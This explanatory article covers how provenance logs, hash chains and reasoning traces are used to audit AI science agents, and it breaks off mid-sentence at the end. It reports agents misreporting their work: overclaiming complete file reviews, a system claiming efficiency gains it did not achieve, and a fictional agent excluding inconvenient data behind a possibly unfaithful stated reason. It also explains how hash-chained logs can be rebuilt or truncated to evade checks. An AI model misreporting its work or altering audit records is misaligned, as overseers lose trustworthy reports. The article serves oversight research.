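# Provenance logs and reasoning traces as audit records for AI science agents

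## What is an AI science agent, and what would an audit of its work look at?

An AI science agent is a computer system in which a large language model plans a scientific task, calls tools to carry it out and reports a conclusion. The tools may be a programming environment, a chemical database or a laboratory instrument. Some agents work only on data that people have already collected, while others take part in the experiment. For example, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a group of agents that measure, analyse and decide what to do next, while one scientist gives general guidance.

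A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the harness sends the model a prompt, runs whatever tool the model calls, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until a stopping condition is met. The paper treats the tools as part of the agent's environment, since the agent gets information about the world only from the descriptions and results it receives.

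A long run contains many such turns, and the scientist who commissioned it often reads only the final report. An audit is an attempt to check how the agent produced that report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after the run. It calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and the model's written reasoning, including the plans it rejected. The audit record is everything kept for this purpose, including code and data.

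### One run, from question to conclusion

The following run is fictional, but each step is ordinary. An education department gives an agent a spreadsheet on 240 schools and asks whether a free-breakfast programme raised attendance. Ninety-six schools joined the programme and 144 did not. Eighteen of the 96 left within a year. According to the accompanying codebook, head teachers decided whether their school joined, and a 0 in a monthly attendance column means that the school sent in no figure.

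The agent first asks the harness to open both files. Each such request is a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. The agent then writes a script that averages each school's monthly attendance and compares the schools that joined with the rest, using a regression that adjusts for school size and local income. The harness runs the script on all 240 schools. Adjusted attendance is 0.6 percentage points higher in the schools that joined, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 2.0, so the data are compatible with no difference.

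At this point the agent writes to itself that schools that left early got little of the programme, so the analysis should cover those that stayed. Text like this, which a model produces before an action or answer, is its reasoning trace. The agent saves a new table without the 18 leavers as `sample_222.csv`, an intermediate file. The same regression on this table gives 1.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.3. The agent also considers comparing each school's attendance before and after it joined, writes that the earlier years look incomplete, and never runs that analysis.

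The agent concludes in its report, "Free breakfasts raised attendance by 1.8 percentage points." Under a heading for rejected alternatives, it adds that it left out the 18 schools because they "did not receive the full programme". This is a stated reason, a justification the agent writes for the record.

### What the harness observed and what the agent wrote

The agent dropped two alternative analyses in this run. An auditor has the script, the call and the result for the analysis of all 240 schools, but only the agent's sentences about the before-and-after comparison.

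| Item in the run | Where it comes from | What an auditor can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on 240 schools, with its result | The harness logged the call and the output | The analysis ran, and gave 0.6 before the agent excluded any school |
| `sample_222.csv` | The harness ran the code that saved it | Which schools the second regression used |
| Lines about schools that left early | The agent wrote them; the harness stored them | The agent produced these words at this point |
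| "Did not receive the full programme" | The agent wrote it for the report | The justification on offer |

The third row causes confusion because a harness can store a reasoning trace as exactly as it stores a tool call, with a time beside each line. The stored trace proves that the agent wrote those words, but not that they are true.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents. A session leaves a stated plan, a log of executed tool calls and a final report. The agent writes the plan and the report but not the log. Across 5,851 sessions with real developers, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This low share is not a fault in itself, because a summary should leave out most steps. It is more troubling that reports covered the same share of actions whether or not the session later needed human correction,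 so their coverage gave the developer no warning. The study could not establish how often reports were false, because the language model that judged the agents' claims accepted them far more readily than a human coder did.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reporting on a narrower task. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about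 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The tasks were code and document review, so the percentages may not carry over to science. The method does carry over, because it only requires comparing an agent's claim with a log that the agent did not write.

Logs also leave out the agent's reasons. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that a record of task B following task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. The breakfast log shows a result of 0.6, then the exclusion, then a result of 1.8. It doesn't show whether the agent excluded the schools because they had received little of the programme or because 0.6 looked like a failure. For that, the auditor has to turn to the agent's own words, which are the less reliable part of the record.

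### Three ways for the run to go wrong

The breakfast run contains three errors, each of a different kind.

The script averaged the zeros in the attendance columns as if no pupil had come to school in those months. This is an execution error, meaning a step carried out wrongly. Anyone can see the mistake by comparing the script with the codebook, which provides a fixed standard.

Leaving out the 18 schools is a framing error, meaning a wrong or slanted choice of what to ask, measure, include or compare. Some of those schools may have left because the breakfasts weren't improving attendance, so removing them from only one side of the comparison biases the result in the programme's favour. The code did what the agent meant it to do. Someone who wanted to know how schools fare when they keep the programme might well restrict the sample this way, but the department asked a different question.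 Calling the exclusion an error therefore requires a judgement about the question, and two competent auditors could disagree about it.

The word "raised" is an interpretation error, a conclusion that the results do not support. Head teachers chose whether to join, and well-run schools may have been more likely to join and also more likely to have good attendance anyway. The regression supports the weaker claim that attendance was higher in schools that joined and stayed. If the agent had written that instead, it would have avoided the interpretation error, but it still would not have answered the department's question.

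### Reasoning that is easy to read and reasoning that is true to the decision

Because the log doesn't record reasons, an audit depends heavily on the quality of the reasoning trace. Two properties of the trace are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or stated reason reflects what produced the decision, and legibility is how easily a reader can follow it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a closely related distinction between an explanation that accurately reflects a model's reasoning process and one that people find convincing, and warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

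Suppose the agent dropped the 18 schools because the first estimate was disappointing. Its lines about schools that got little of the programme would then be legible but unfaithful. If it had instead written a string of half-words in two languages that decoded to "without leavers the effect is significant, use that", the trace would be faithful, but few readers could follow it. An auditor would at least see that the garbled trace needed decoding, but would see nothing in the legible one to prompt a closer look.

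Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, make the same separation in their scoring scheme. They score legibility from 0 to 4 by whether a person could follow the text, so a trace can earn full marks even if it is confused or uninformative about the model's final output. They score coverage separately, by whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same output, and even an encoded trace can earn full marks for this. On hard exam and puzzle questions that five models had answered correctly, average legibility ranged from about 97% to almost 100% of the maximum. Readable reasoning is therefore normal, at least on such questions, and an auditor can learn little from readability alone. Emmons and colleagues do not score faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can yet read a model's internal computation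 as a chain of reasoning. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by changing one thing in the prompt and checking whether the answer and trace change together.

The distinction also affects how to read research on agents' traces. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of the traces they analysed, the agent gathered some piece of evidence but did not incorporate it. Strictly, this finding is about what the agents wrote, since an agent might use a result without mentioning it or mention one that made no difference. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the steps in the traces, including its own. Its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 25 traces.

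### DENDRAL and the older kind of record

Scientific software did not always have this problem. DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford group began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe its three stages in *DENDRAL*. A planning stage turned the spectrum and other chemical knowledge into constraints. A generator then listed every structure that met them, without duplicates. Finally, a testing stage predicted each candidate's spectrum and ranked candidates highly if their predicted spectra were close to the real one. The predictions came from written rules about which bonds break in which structures, and each predicted peak had a label identifying the rule component behind it.

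In one recorded session, the chemist entered ten numbered statements about a compound with twelve carbon atoms, fourteen hydrogens and one oxygen. One was a bare assumption that the molecule had no rings of three or four atoms. The program returned 47 structures. If a structure was missing, one of the constraints had excluded it. A chemist who doubted the assumption about rings could delete it and run the program again. Lindsay and colleagues write that the program pruned hypotheses only "for reasons explicitly stated in the constraints". The breakfast run provides no similarly strong guarantee about rejected alternatives.

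The guarantee did not cover the constraints, which people often supplied and could get wrong. Human chemists were also less explicit than the program. When the DENDRAL group gave the program the published constraints from about a dozen papers, it often found other structures that fitted them equally well. The chemist's answer was right in all but one case, which suggests that the chemists had relied on knowledge they did not report. Human-written papers also omit reasons, so an agent's record can improve on them without being perfect.

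DENDRAL's makers expected it to keep a trace of its reasoning steps, as a good assistant keeps a laboratory notebook. Those steps were applications of written rules, so the trace recorded what the program did. A language model's choices come from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, which contain no written rule for schools that leave a breakfast programme. What is now called the model's reasoning trace is another output of those weights, so it is not necessarily a record of how the model made its choices.

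The harness is still ordinary code that an auditor can read, but the important decisions may arise elsewhere. Ríos-García and colleagues ran three models in two harness designs, over 25,000 times in total. The model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. Two fairly simple designs are weak evidence for a general rule, and a harness that forced particular checks might matter more.

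### Working back from the conclusion

A full log of a run is too long to read usefully from start to finish. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) have the reviewer start with a reported claim and ask which file holds the evidence for it, what action produced that file and what check, if any, validated it. Their software links these items in a graph to speed up the search. They caution that the links are a language model's interpretation of the captured records, which don't depend on the links. The auditor can also be a model. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that gives separate audit agents access to its saved states, memory files and version history. In one configuration, these agents have read-only access to everything.

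*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor would want to know, including where a result came from, what supports a claim and what the agent discarded. In the paper's worked example, an agent writes that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. Software with access to both the sentence and the logged value can flag the mismatch without anyone reading the rest of the run.

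The breakfast report would pass that check, because the report and the regression output both give 1.8 points. To find the zeros, the auditor has to compare the script with the codebook. The record shows the exclusion of the 18 schools and the earlier estimate of 0.6, but to call the exclusion slanted, the auditor must judge why it was made, and the record may not contain the real motive. The facts that count against the word "raised" are all in the codebook, but no failed step or mismatched number would lead the auditor to look there.

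## How are tool calls and data recorded, and what does the record prove?

To trace the 1.8 in the breakfast report back to the original spreadsheet, an auditor needs a log that links each result to the step that produced it, and each step to its inputs. The auditor also needs a reason to trust the log.

### The graph behind one number

Many provenance systems describe these links with PROV, a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a number. An activity, such as a script run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

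Seven relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. One entity *wasDerivedFrom* another if the earlier one affected it, and one activity *wasInformedBy* another if it used something the other had generated. The last three assign responsibility: *wasAttributedTo* links an entity to an agent, *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to an agent, and *actedOnBehalfOf* links one agent to another.

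For the breakfast estimate, the graph would contain these links:

```
report           wasDerivedFrom      estimate_1.8
estimate_1.8     wasGeneratedBy      regression_2
regression_2     used                sample_222.csv
sample_222.csv   wasGeneratedBy      filter_step
filter_step      used                spreadsheet_240
regression_2     wasAssociatedWith   science_agent
science_agent    actedOnBehalfOf     education_department
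```

An auditor who follows the links from the report back to the spreadsheet will notice that 18 schools disappeared between two tables. An auditor who traces only how 1.8 was produced would miss the estimate of 0.6, because it came from a separate regression on the full spreadsheet.

W3C warns that use does not imply derivation. In its example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting would not normally count as derived from it. Similarly, the agent in the breakfast run opened the codebook, then wrote a script that ignored its warning about zeros. Software can automatically log that a file was opened, but someone has to compare the codebook with the script to find out whether one affected the other. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation.

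### Adding the model's calls to the graph

PROV has a type for agents but none for prompts or model responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds both. It treats a call to a language model as an activity that uses a prompt and a named model with its settings, and generates a response attributed to the AI agent. Running a tool is another activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. The agent's decision is a data entity like any other, so later steps can use it.

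In the breakfast graph, this would place a model call before the filter step. The prompt for that call contained the 0.6, because the harness had added the first regression's output to the conversation. An auditor tracing back from `sample_222.csv` would therefore find the earlier estimate, but that would not show that it led to the exclusion. The prompt also contained the codebook and everything else the agent had read, so the link shows only that the 0.6 was in the model's input when it wrote the filter.

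A programmer captures all this by putting a short marker, called a decorator, above the code of each tool. The decorator saves the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs, and a wrapper around the model saves its prompts and responses. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Poteet and colleagues, 2025) includes an example record from the same software, taken from a chemistry workflow. Its "used" field holds input energies and two molecular fragments, its "generated" field holds the computed bond energy, and other fields give the times and the machine. The software can also monitor databases, message queues and files without changes to the application's code. Decorators record finer detail, but only for tools that a programmer has marked.

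PROV-AGENT was evaluated through a demonstration on a workflow that imitates one Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing. In the laboratory's workflow, a metal 3D printer sends sensor data after each layer, a physics model simulates options for the next layer, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. The live connection from the sensors to the simulation was still under development. The demonstration covered five kinds of query, such as finding the prompt behind a surprising decision or the later steps it affected. The paper does not measure how many events the software missed or whether the queries helped anyone find a mistake. One query, meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, returns the model's response. The graph shows exactly where that text came from, but not whether it accurately describes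 how the model reached the decision.

### Recording from outside the agent

K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer, monitors its agent's actions and adds one line to a text file for each tool call. The agent has no part in writing this log. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that makes the application, argue that a record the agent could write would not be evidence about the agent. The log is append-only, meaning the application adds lines but never changes old ones. Each line gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model in use, and the files the step read and wrote.

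Each file also gets a fingerprint from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the breakfast agent corrects the zeros and redraws a chart that an earlier notebook entry cites, the entry will still describe the old chart. The application can flag the entry because the chart file's fingerprint has changed since the agent wrote the entry.

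The application labels each link between a step and a file by how certain it is. If the agent opens a file with a tool that names the file, the link is "observed". Most analysis scripts are run by shell commands, and the program a command starts can touch many files that the command does not name. The application therefore compares the working folder before and after the command. If `sample_222.csv` is present only afterwards, the application attributes the file to the command and labels the link observed. If a neighbouring step could have made the change instead, the application downgrades the link to "inferred". A link based only on the model's own statement is "declared", and the application never upgrades it.

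The folder comparison has limitations, most of which Brueckner and colleagues report. It misses a rewritten file that keeps its old size and modification time, and it can miss a command that finishes before the first survey of the folder is complete. Reading a file changes nothing in the folder, so the comparison cannot show which table a regression read, and the auditor has to get that from the script. The log also omits software versions, random seeds and any work on remote machines. Brueckner and colleagues tested their product against two commercial platforms, but they scored the files each one delivered, not this log, so their results include no error rate for the links.

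The agent is also not fully separated from the log. It has no tool for writing to the log, but it runs shell commands with the researcher's permissions, and the log is a text file in the project folder, so a command could in principle alter it.

### What a hash chain reveals

A hash chain is a common way to make such alterations visible. Each entry gets a code that depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

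hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Take three entries from the breakfast run:

- e₁: regression on 240 schools, estimate 0.6
- e₂: saved `sample_222.csv`
- e₃: regression on 222 schools, estimate 1.8

The log stores the hashes h₁ = H(h₀, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, e₃). Software checks the log by recomputing the hashes from the start and looking for the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a version that also hashes a sequence number, so the software can report a gap in the numbering separately from an altered entry.

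If someone later changes the 0.6 in e₁ to 1.6, the recomputed code no longer matches the stored h₁. If they also replace h₁, the check fails at the next entry, because h₂ was computed from the old h₁. Deleting e₁ or swapping two entries also makes the check fail.

However, the editor can also recompute h₂ and h₃. The new chain is then consistent, and only someone who kept the old h₃ elsewhere can detect the change. Cutting off e₃ is even easier. The first two entries still form a valid chain, so, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the result looks the same as a log that was always shorter. Adding a secret key to the hash stops people who can edit the log but don't have the key, but not the agent's operator if the operator holds it.

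A chain cannot reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start. If the harness wrongly records 1.6 at the time, the chain protects that value from later changes. If the first regression runs somewhere the harness does not monitor, the chain starts with e₂ and passes every check. *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes honest recording at the time of capture, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal.

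| What happens | Chain alone | Chain, with its last code held by an outsider | Second log by another party, if it covers the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry but not the later codes | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Someone cuts off the latest entries | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Someone edits an entry and rebuilds the chain | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
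| The harness writes a false entry | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it |
| The harness leaves an event out | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it |

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the last two rows on a coding harness. They gave it a hash chain over its own record, then made it omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a second log, kept by a separate process, exposed the alteration in all 28. This log recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. In a later test, with all the rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

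Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its records were missing some tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none produced a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

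The tasks were short coding jobs, and a second log of this kind might be less useful for science. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test into a passed one before the model saw it, so the log of the model's traffic also contained the false result. The second log still showed the change because the operating system had recorded that the test program ended with a failure code. A regression program would end with a success code whether the result was 0.6 or 1.8, so the code wouldn't reveal that the harness had changed one to the other.

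An agent's own log cannot show that nothing is missing from it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two histories leave identical logs. In one, a claim about the agent is true. In the other, the agent also did something that makes the claim false, and left it out of the log. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can never safely confirm the claim, but one reliably recorded exception is enough to refute it.

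The claim might be that a science agent ran only these two regressions. A third regression in the computing cluster's job list would disprove that, but a log written only by the agent's side cannot confirm it, however well the log is sealed. The number of regressions matters because a reader would judge the 1.8 differently if it came after twenty other attempts.

### Seven months of a shared laboratory notebook

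Everyday records often have a simpler fault, a missing link between a number and its source. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) audited seven months of a notebook that people and agents shared in a materials laboratory. The notebook had received 7,710 writes, 26% of them from agents. The audit traced eight studies from the physical sample to the stored number. Samples mostly stayed linked to their raw files, apart from some missing attachments, but the link from the file to the number was lost.

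The six studies that people had recorded contained 26 stored values. Software that extracts results from instrument files gave the same number for 13 of them, gave a different number for 4, and found no matching quantity in any attached file for the other 9. In one study, the stored hardness was 14.1 gigapascals, but the software now read 8.97 from the file. The file or the software might have changed, or the person might have selected different measurement points. The database alone was not enough to determine the cause, because the notebook did not store the software's version with any value and 62% of its files had no fingerprint. The database had also accepted an implausible coating thickness of 319.4 metres.

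The two studies that agents recorded had the opposite problem. The agents named the source files in their free text, and the numbers that Penkov and Shen spot-checked all matched. But the agents put no results in the table of values, where software could have checked them. One study's table had 14 input settings, and the other's was empty, though that study had 397 attached files.

Penkov and Shen then changed the notebook to record each number's source file, the extraction software and its version, and any selection the analyst made. The notebook can later repeat the extraction and flag any number that differs. Agents recorded two new studies this way, and all 46 values passed. Two studies are a small test, and Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook. The check also compares each number only with its source file, so a wrong value from a badly calibrated instrument would pass.

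### Replaying a log and rerunning an agent

The notebook can repeat an extraction because the same software gives the same number for the same file. An agent may not make the same choices twice, so "reproducing the run" can mean two things. In a replay, software takes the model's outputs from the log and may execute the recorded code again. In a rerun, the agent gets the original task and makes its choices again. *NovaFabric* (2026) treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment, because companies change the models they host.

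A replay can be exact, but only if the record includes everything the code relied on. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replayed six recorded failures without calling a model and got identical results 20 times in a row, though the model in these recordings was simulated. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) executed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Printed output, database changes and test results all matched the originals in 42 cases. When they reset the random-number generator before each step, the count rose to 68.

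Most of that difference was trivial, such as the expiry time of a login. When only database changes and test results were compared, resetting the generator gained 4 cases instead of 26. But in one case, two replays agreed on everything that Liu and Lu checked, and then the same next command changed their databases differently because their random-number generators were at different points, which no output had shown. The seeds missing from K-Dense BYOK's log therefore matter. Packaging the software in a container, a common remedy, does not fill the gap because, as Alnasir notes, a container does not identify the seed, the exact data or the choices made during the run.

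Reruns vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) traces this to computer arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests the provider's servers handle together. Reruns can also differ in their conclusions. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports that two runs of the same model on identical data reached opposite yes-or-no conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on which of three models was used. A fourth model, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent. When the data contained a weak real effect, its three runs all agreed on only 15% of samples.

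Every replay of the breakfast run would give 0.6 and then 1.8, and would average in the zeros. This would confirm that the recorded code produced the reported number. If the department instead reran the agent twenty times and it dropped the 18 schools in eight of them, the department would learn that the headline result depended on a choice the agent makes less than half the time. It would not learn which choice was right, or why the agent chose as it did in the original run.

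### A complete record of a doubtful choice

If the department had every safeguard at once (a graph with all the model calls, fingerprints for the files, a final hash held by an outsider, and a second log of everything on the machine), it could be confident that the agent ran only these two regressions on that machine, that the model had received the 0.6 before it excluded any schools, and that the 1.8 came from the table of 222. The report would still contain all three errors, even though every link in the graph would be correct.

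W3C put PROV's relations in the past tense because they describe what happened. To call a step wrong, an auditor has to compare it with something else, such as the codebook or the question the department asked. PROV lets a log attach a plan to an activity, so that someone can check whether the agent did what it intended. The breakfast agent did what it intended. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that agent records also need links between claims and the evidence that supports or contradicts them. Such links would help an auditor, but someone or something has to read both the claim and the evidence to create them.

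The redesigned notebook has the same limit when it records a physical measurement. To measure the thickness of a coating, an analyst marks one rectangle on the coating and another on the bare surface beside it, and software calculates the difference in height. Penkov and Shen found that different placements gave thicknesses from 230 to 770 nanometres. Because the notebook stores the rectangles' coordinates, an independent script could reproduce a recorded height of 358 nanometres to twelve significant digits. However, the stored selection has no field for justifying where the rectangles were placed.

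## How can a record hold reasons and rejected alternatives?

Like notebooks, most scientific logs leave out the reasons for decisions. *Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) studied an archive of about 118,000 scanning probe microscope measurements from 2023 to 2026. In sessions that a person seemed to be running, the operator often retook an image with different settings. These retries used 31.8% of the measuring time, more than any other type of step. Somebody must have judged each earlier image inadequate, but the files contain only the images and their settings.

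A log that records only actions leaves out the options considered, the reason for choosing one, and what would have changed the choice. Kalinin and colleagues propose that AI-controlled instruments store this information with each action. Their format has fields for the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the estimated value or uncertainty of each, the action chosen, any human override, and the outcome.

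An auditor can't reliably recover an agent's reasons by studying its actions more closely. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe an agent investigating a failing database that produces identical tool logs in two runs. In one run, it checks the program that accepts connections because it plans to check every layer in order. In the other, it makes the same check because an error message pointed there.

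### Writing a reason at every step

Vispute and Kadam of Oracle therefore have the agent state its reasons as it works. In their format, the Agent Execution Record, each tool call has an intent (why the agent is taking the step), an observation (what it concludes from the result) and an inference (how that conclusion changes its strategy). Plans have version numbers, and each revision records the step that prompted it. The final verdict lists the steps that support it and the alternatives the agent rejected, each with a reason and the step that ruled it out. PROV-AGENT would also save any text in which an agent gave a reason, but the Agent Execution Record's separate fields let software compare reasons across hundreds of runs.

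Vispute and Kadam's sample record shows the value of citing a step. The agent rejects a "network partition", a break in communication between machines, saying that all the machines were reachable and citing step 1. But step 1 only looked up a name and got back three addresses, which doesn't show that the machines at those addresses answer. The agent had already made this mistake in its observation field, where it wrote that all three were responding. The next step, which queried every machine, would have been better evidence. Vispute and Kadam do not remark on the error, but a reader can find it quickly by following the citation to the lookup.

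*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) applies a similar idea to scientific tasks. Its published dataset contains 558 runs by seven models on 124 tasks, which range from looking up the properties of aspirin to proposing a new battery material. Each step has nine fields: a number, a time, the phase of the work, the agent's thought, its action, the resulting observation, any error, the agent's stated confidence, and whatever triggered a change of strategy. No field is for rejected options. The trigger field comes closest, but it applies only when the agent changes course. Many runs had few choices between options to record anyway, since the median run by the three leading models had two steps.

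The fields did reveal a difference that wasn't visible in the final answers. An LLM judge rated the three leading models as similarly successful, at 84% to 89%, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 failed steps per run and GPT-5.4 only 0.08. The harness detected these failures itself, from events such as tool exceptions and timeouts. The dataset's counts of reasoning errors are much weaker evidence. Software produced them by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", so an agent that openly corrected itself scored worse than one that never noticed its mistake.

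A field also may not contain what its name suggests. Bansal and Balaji simulated web search in their main runs by having the models draw on their own knowledge. These searches made up 128 of the 1,116 tool calls, and the observation field for those steps contained nothing observed on the web.

### Tying a change of mind to evidence

A reason at each step still leaves the auditor to work out how the agent's opinion developed over a long run. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, keep a separate record for each hypothesis. They tested their system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, on questions about crystals. The agent had to work out which structure a machine-learned model of atomic forces prefers for each compound in a family, and why. The record grows as follows:

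1. The agent registers a hypothesis, a testable result that it predicts, and the probability it gives the hypothesis, with a written rationale.
2. It runs a test with its ordinary tools.
3. It attaches the result as evidence and marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive. For a computation or analysis, it must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. If it doesn't, the software stores the evidence but leaves the probability unchanged.
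4. It states a new probability and explains the change.
5. It can declare the hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2. The software refuses either verdict between those limits. The agent can also shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further, with a reason.
6. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several into a new one, but only if the originals already have evidence or a verdict.

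The software adds every event to a hash-chained log. In one run, the agent considered whether a textbook electronic effect explains how atoms are arranged in a family of oxides. The explanation's score started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 on the evidence. The agent then proposed a refined version, with a score of 0.58, and refuted that too when its score fell to 0.18. The log therefore preserves both rejected explanations and the evidence the agent gave for rejecting them.

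Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that planned, executed and replanned. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools, and each ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates, while the agent with the protocol usually updated its beliefs after a piece of evidence.

This contrast is partly due to the comparison's design, because the planning agent had no tool for recording a belief. The analysis automatically counted an update when the other agent attached evidence and changed its probability, but it relied on a language model to find the planning agent's updates in free text. The result is good evidence that planning alone did not lead this agent to write down its changes of mind, but it does not show that the agent ignored its evidence. The comparison also did not score which agent reached better answers.

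The agent also chooses the protocol's probabilities and certifies its own tests. The software does not calculate a new probability from the evidence, so an agent could close a question simply by writing 0.19. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that every hypothesis starting above 0.7 ended as supported. They note that this might reflect lenient testing, or the agent may have been right to be confident. They suggest checking the evidence automatically or with an independent auditor. The protocol also requires a capable model. In one of three runs with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of them.

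*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes claim-level auditability, in which a graph connects sources and reasoning steps to the claims in the finished report. Each link records whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. The paper argues that ordinary logs are not enough, using a case from The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The system tried to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks and found that its method increased it, but reported improved efficiency, citing higher accuracy. The logs showed what had run, but evaluators spent hours working out how the system had got from those results to that claim.

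Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such a graph. Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources. Soundness is the share of citations in which the source really does imply the claim. Audit effort is the time an expert needs to check a claim. The fourth, contradiction transparency, is a fraction:

contradiction transparency = conflicts the system reports ÷ conflicts that exist among its sources

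For the breakfast report, the graph would link the word "raised" to the estimate of 1.8 as support. It should also link the word to the estimate of 0.6, and to the codebook's statement that head teachers chose whether to join, as evidence against. The score's denominator is hard to establish because someone has to find all the conflicts. If the agent's own graph is the only list, a conflict that the agent overlooks is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the score does not fall. The proposal is a position paper and has no tested system that would show how often this happens.

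### Working out afterwards who decided

If an agent's conversations contain its decisions, an audit can extract them without the agent having to fill in a form. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes an audit that did this using complete transcripts of three experiments. A language model identified ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and noted who contributed each. It then linked every idea to the message in which it was adopted, deferred or declined, and every correction to the people or agents who made, noticed and fixed the error. A link counted only if at least two of three separate checks by the model agreed.

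Depending on the experiment, 44% to 52% of decisions drew on another participant's idea or evidence. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, it was the scientist slightly more than half the time. Such a record would show the education department that only the agent had approved leaving out the 18 schools.

The reconstruction is more reliable for overall patterns than for any single case. Two models from another company confirmed 79–94% of the chains of events they checked, and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. The main patterns held when the analysis used only chains that both outside models had confirmed. An auditor who needs to know who approved a particular action should still check the transcript.

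Even a correct record of approval may not describe what happened next. In the third experiment, the team set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the measurements stayed on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. The scientist noticed this on a plot, and another agent found that the code was not applying the setting.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that also extracts decisions from conversations, at the end of each working session. It organizes what it extracts into a graph of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction, and tags each suggestion as the user's or the AI's. Each dead end keeps the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. In tests on five open-ended research tasks, these records helped later agents make faster progress, though they could also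 discourage a capable agent from trying something different. Extraction saves researchers from writing the records themselves, but it adds another layer of interpretation between the auditor and the original decision.

### The comparison that the breakfast agent never ran

The breakfast agent wrote one sentence about why it did not compare each school's attendance before and after it joined. If a form had asked for more, the entry might look like this:

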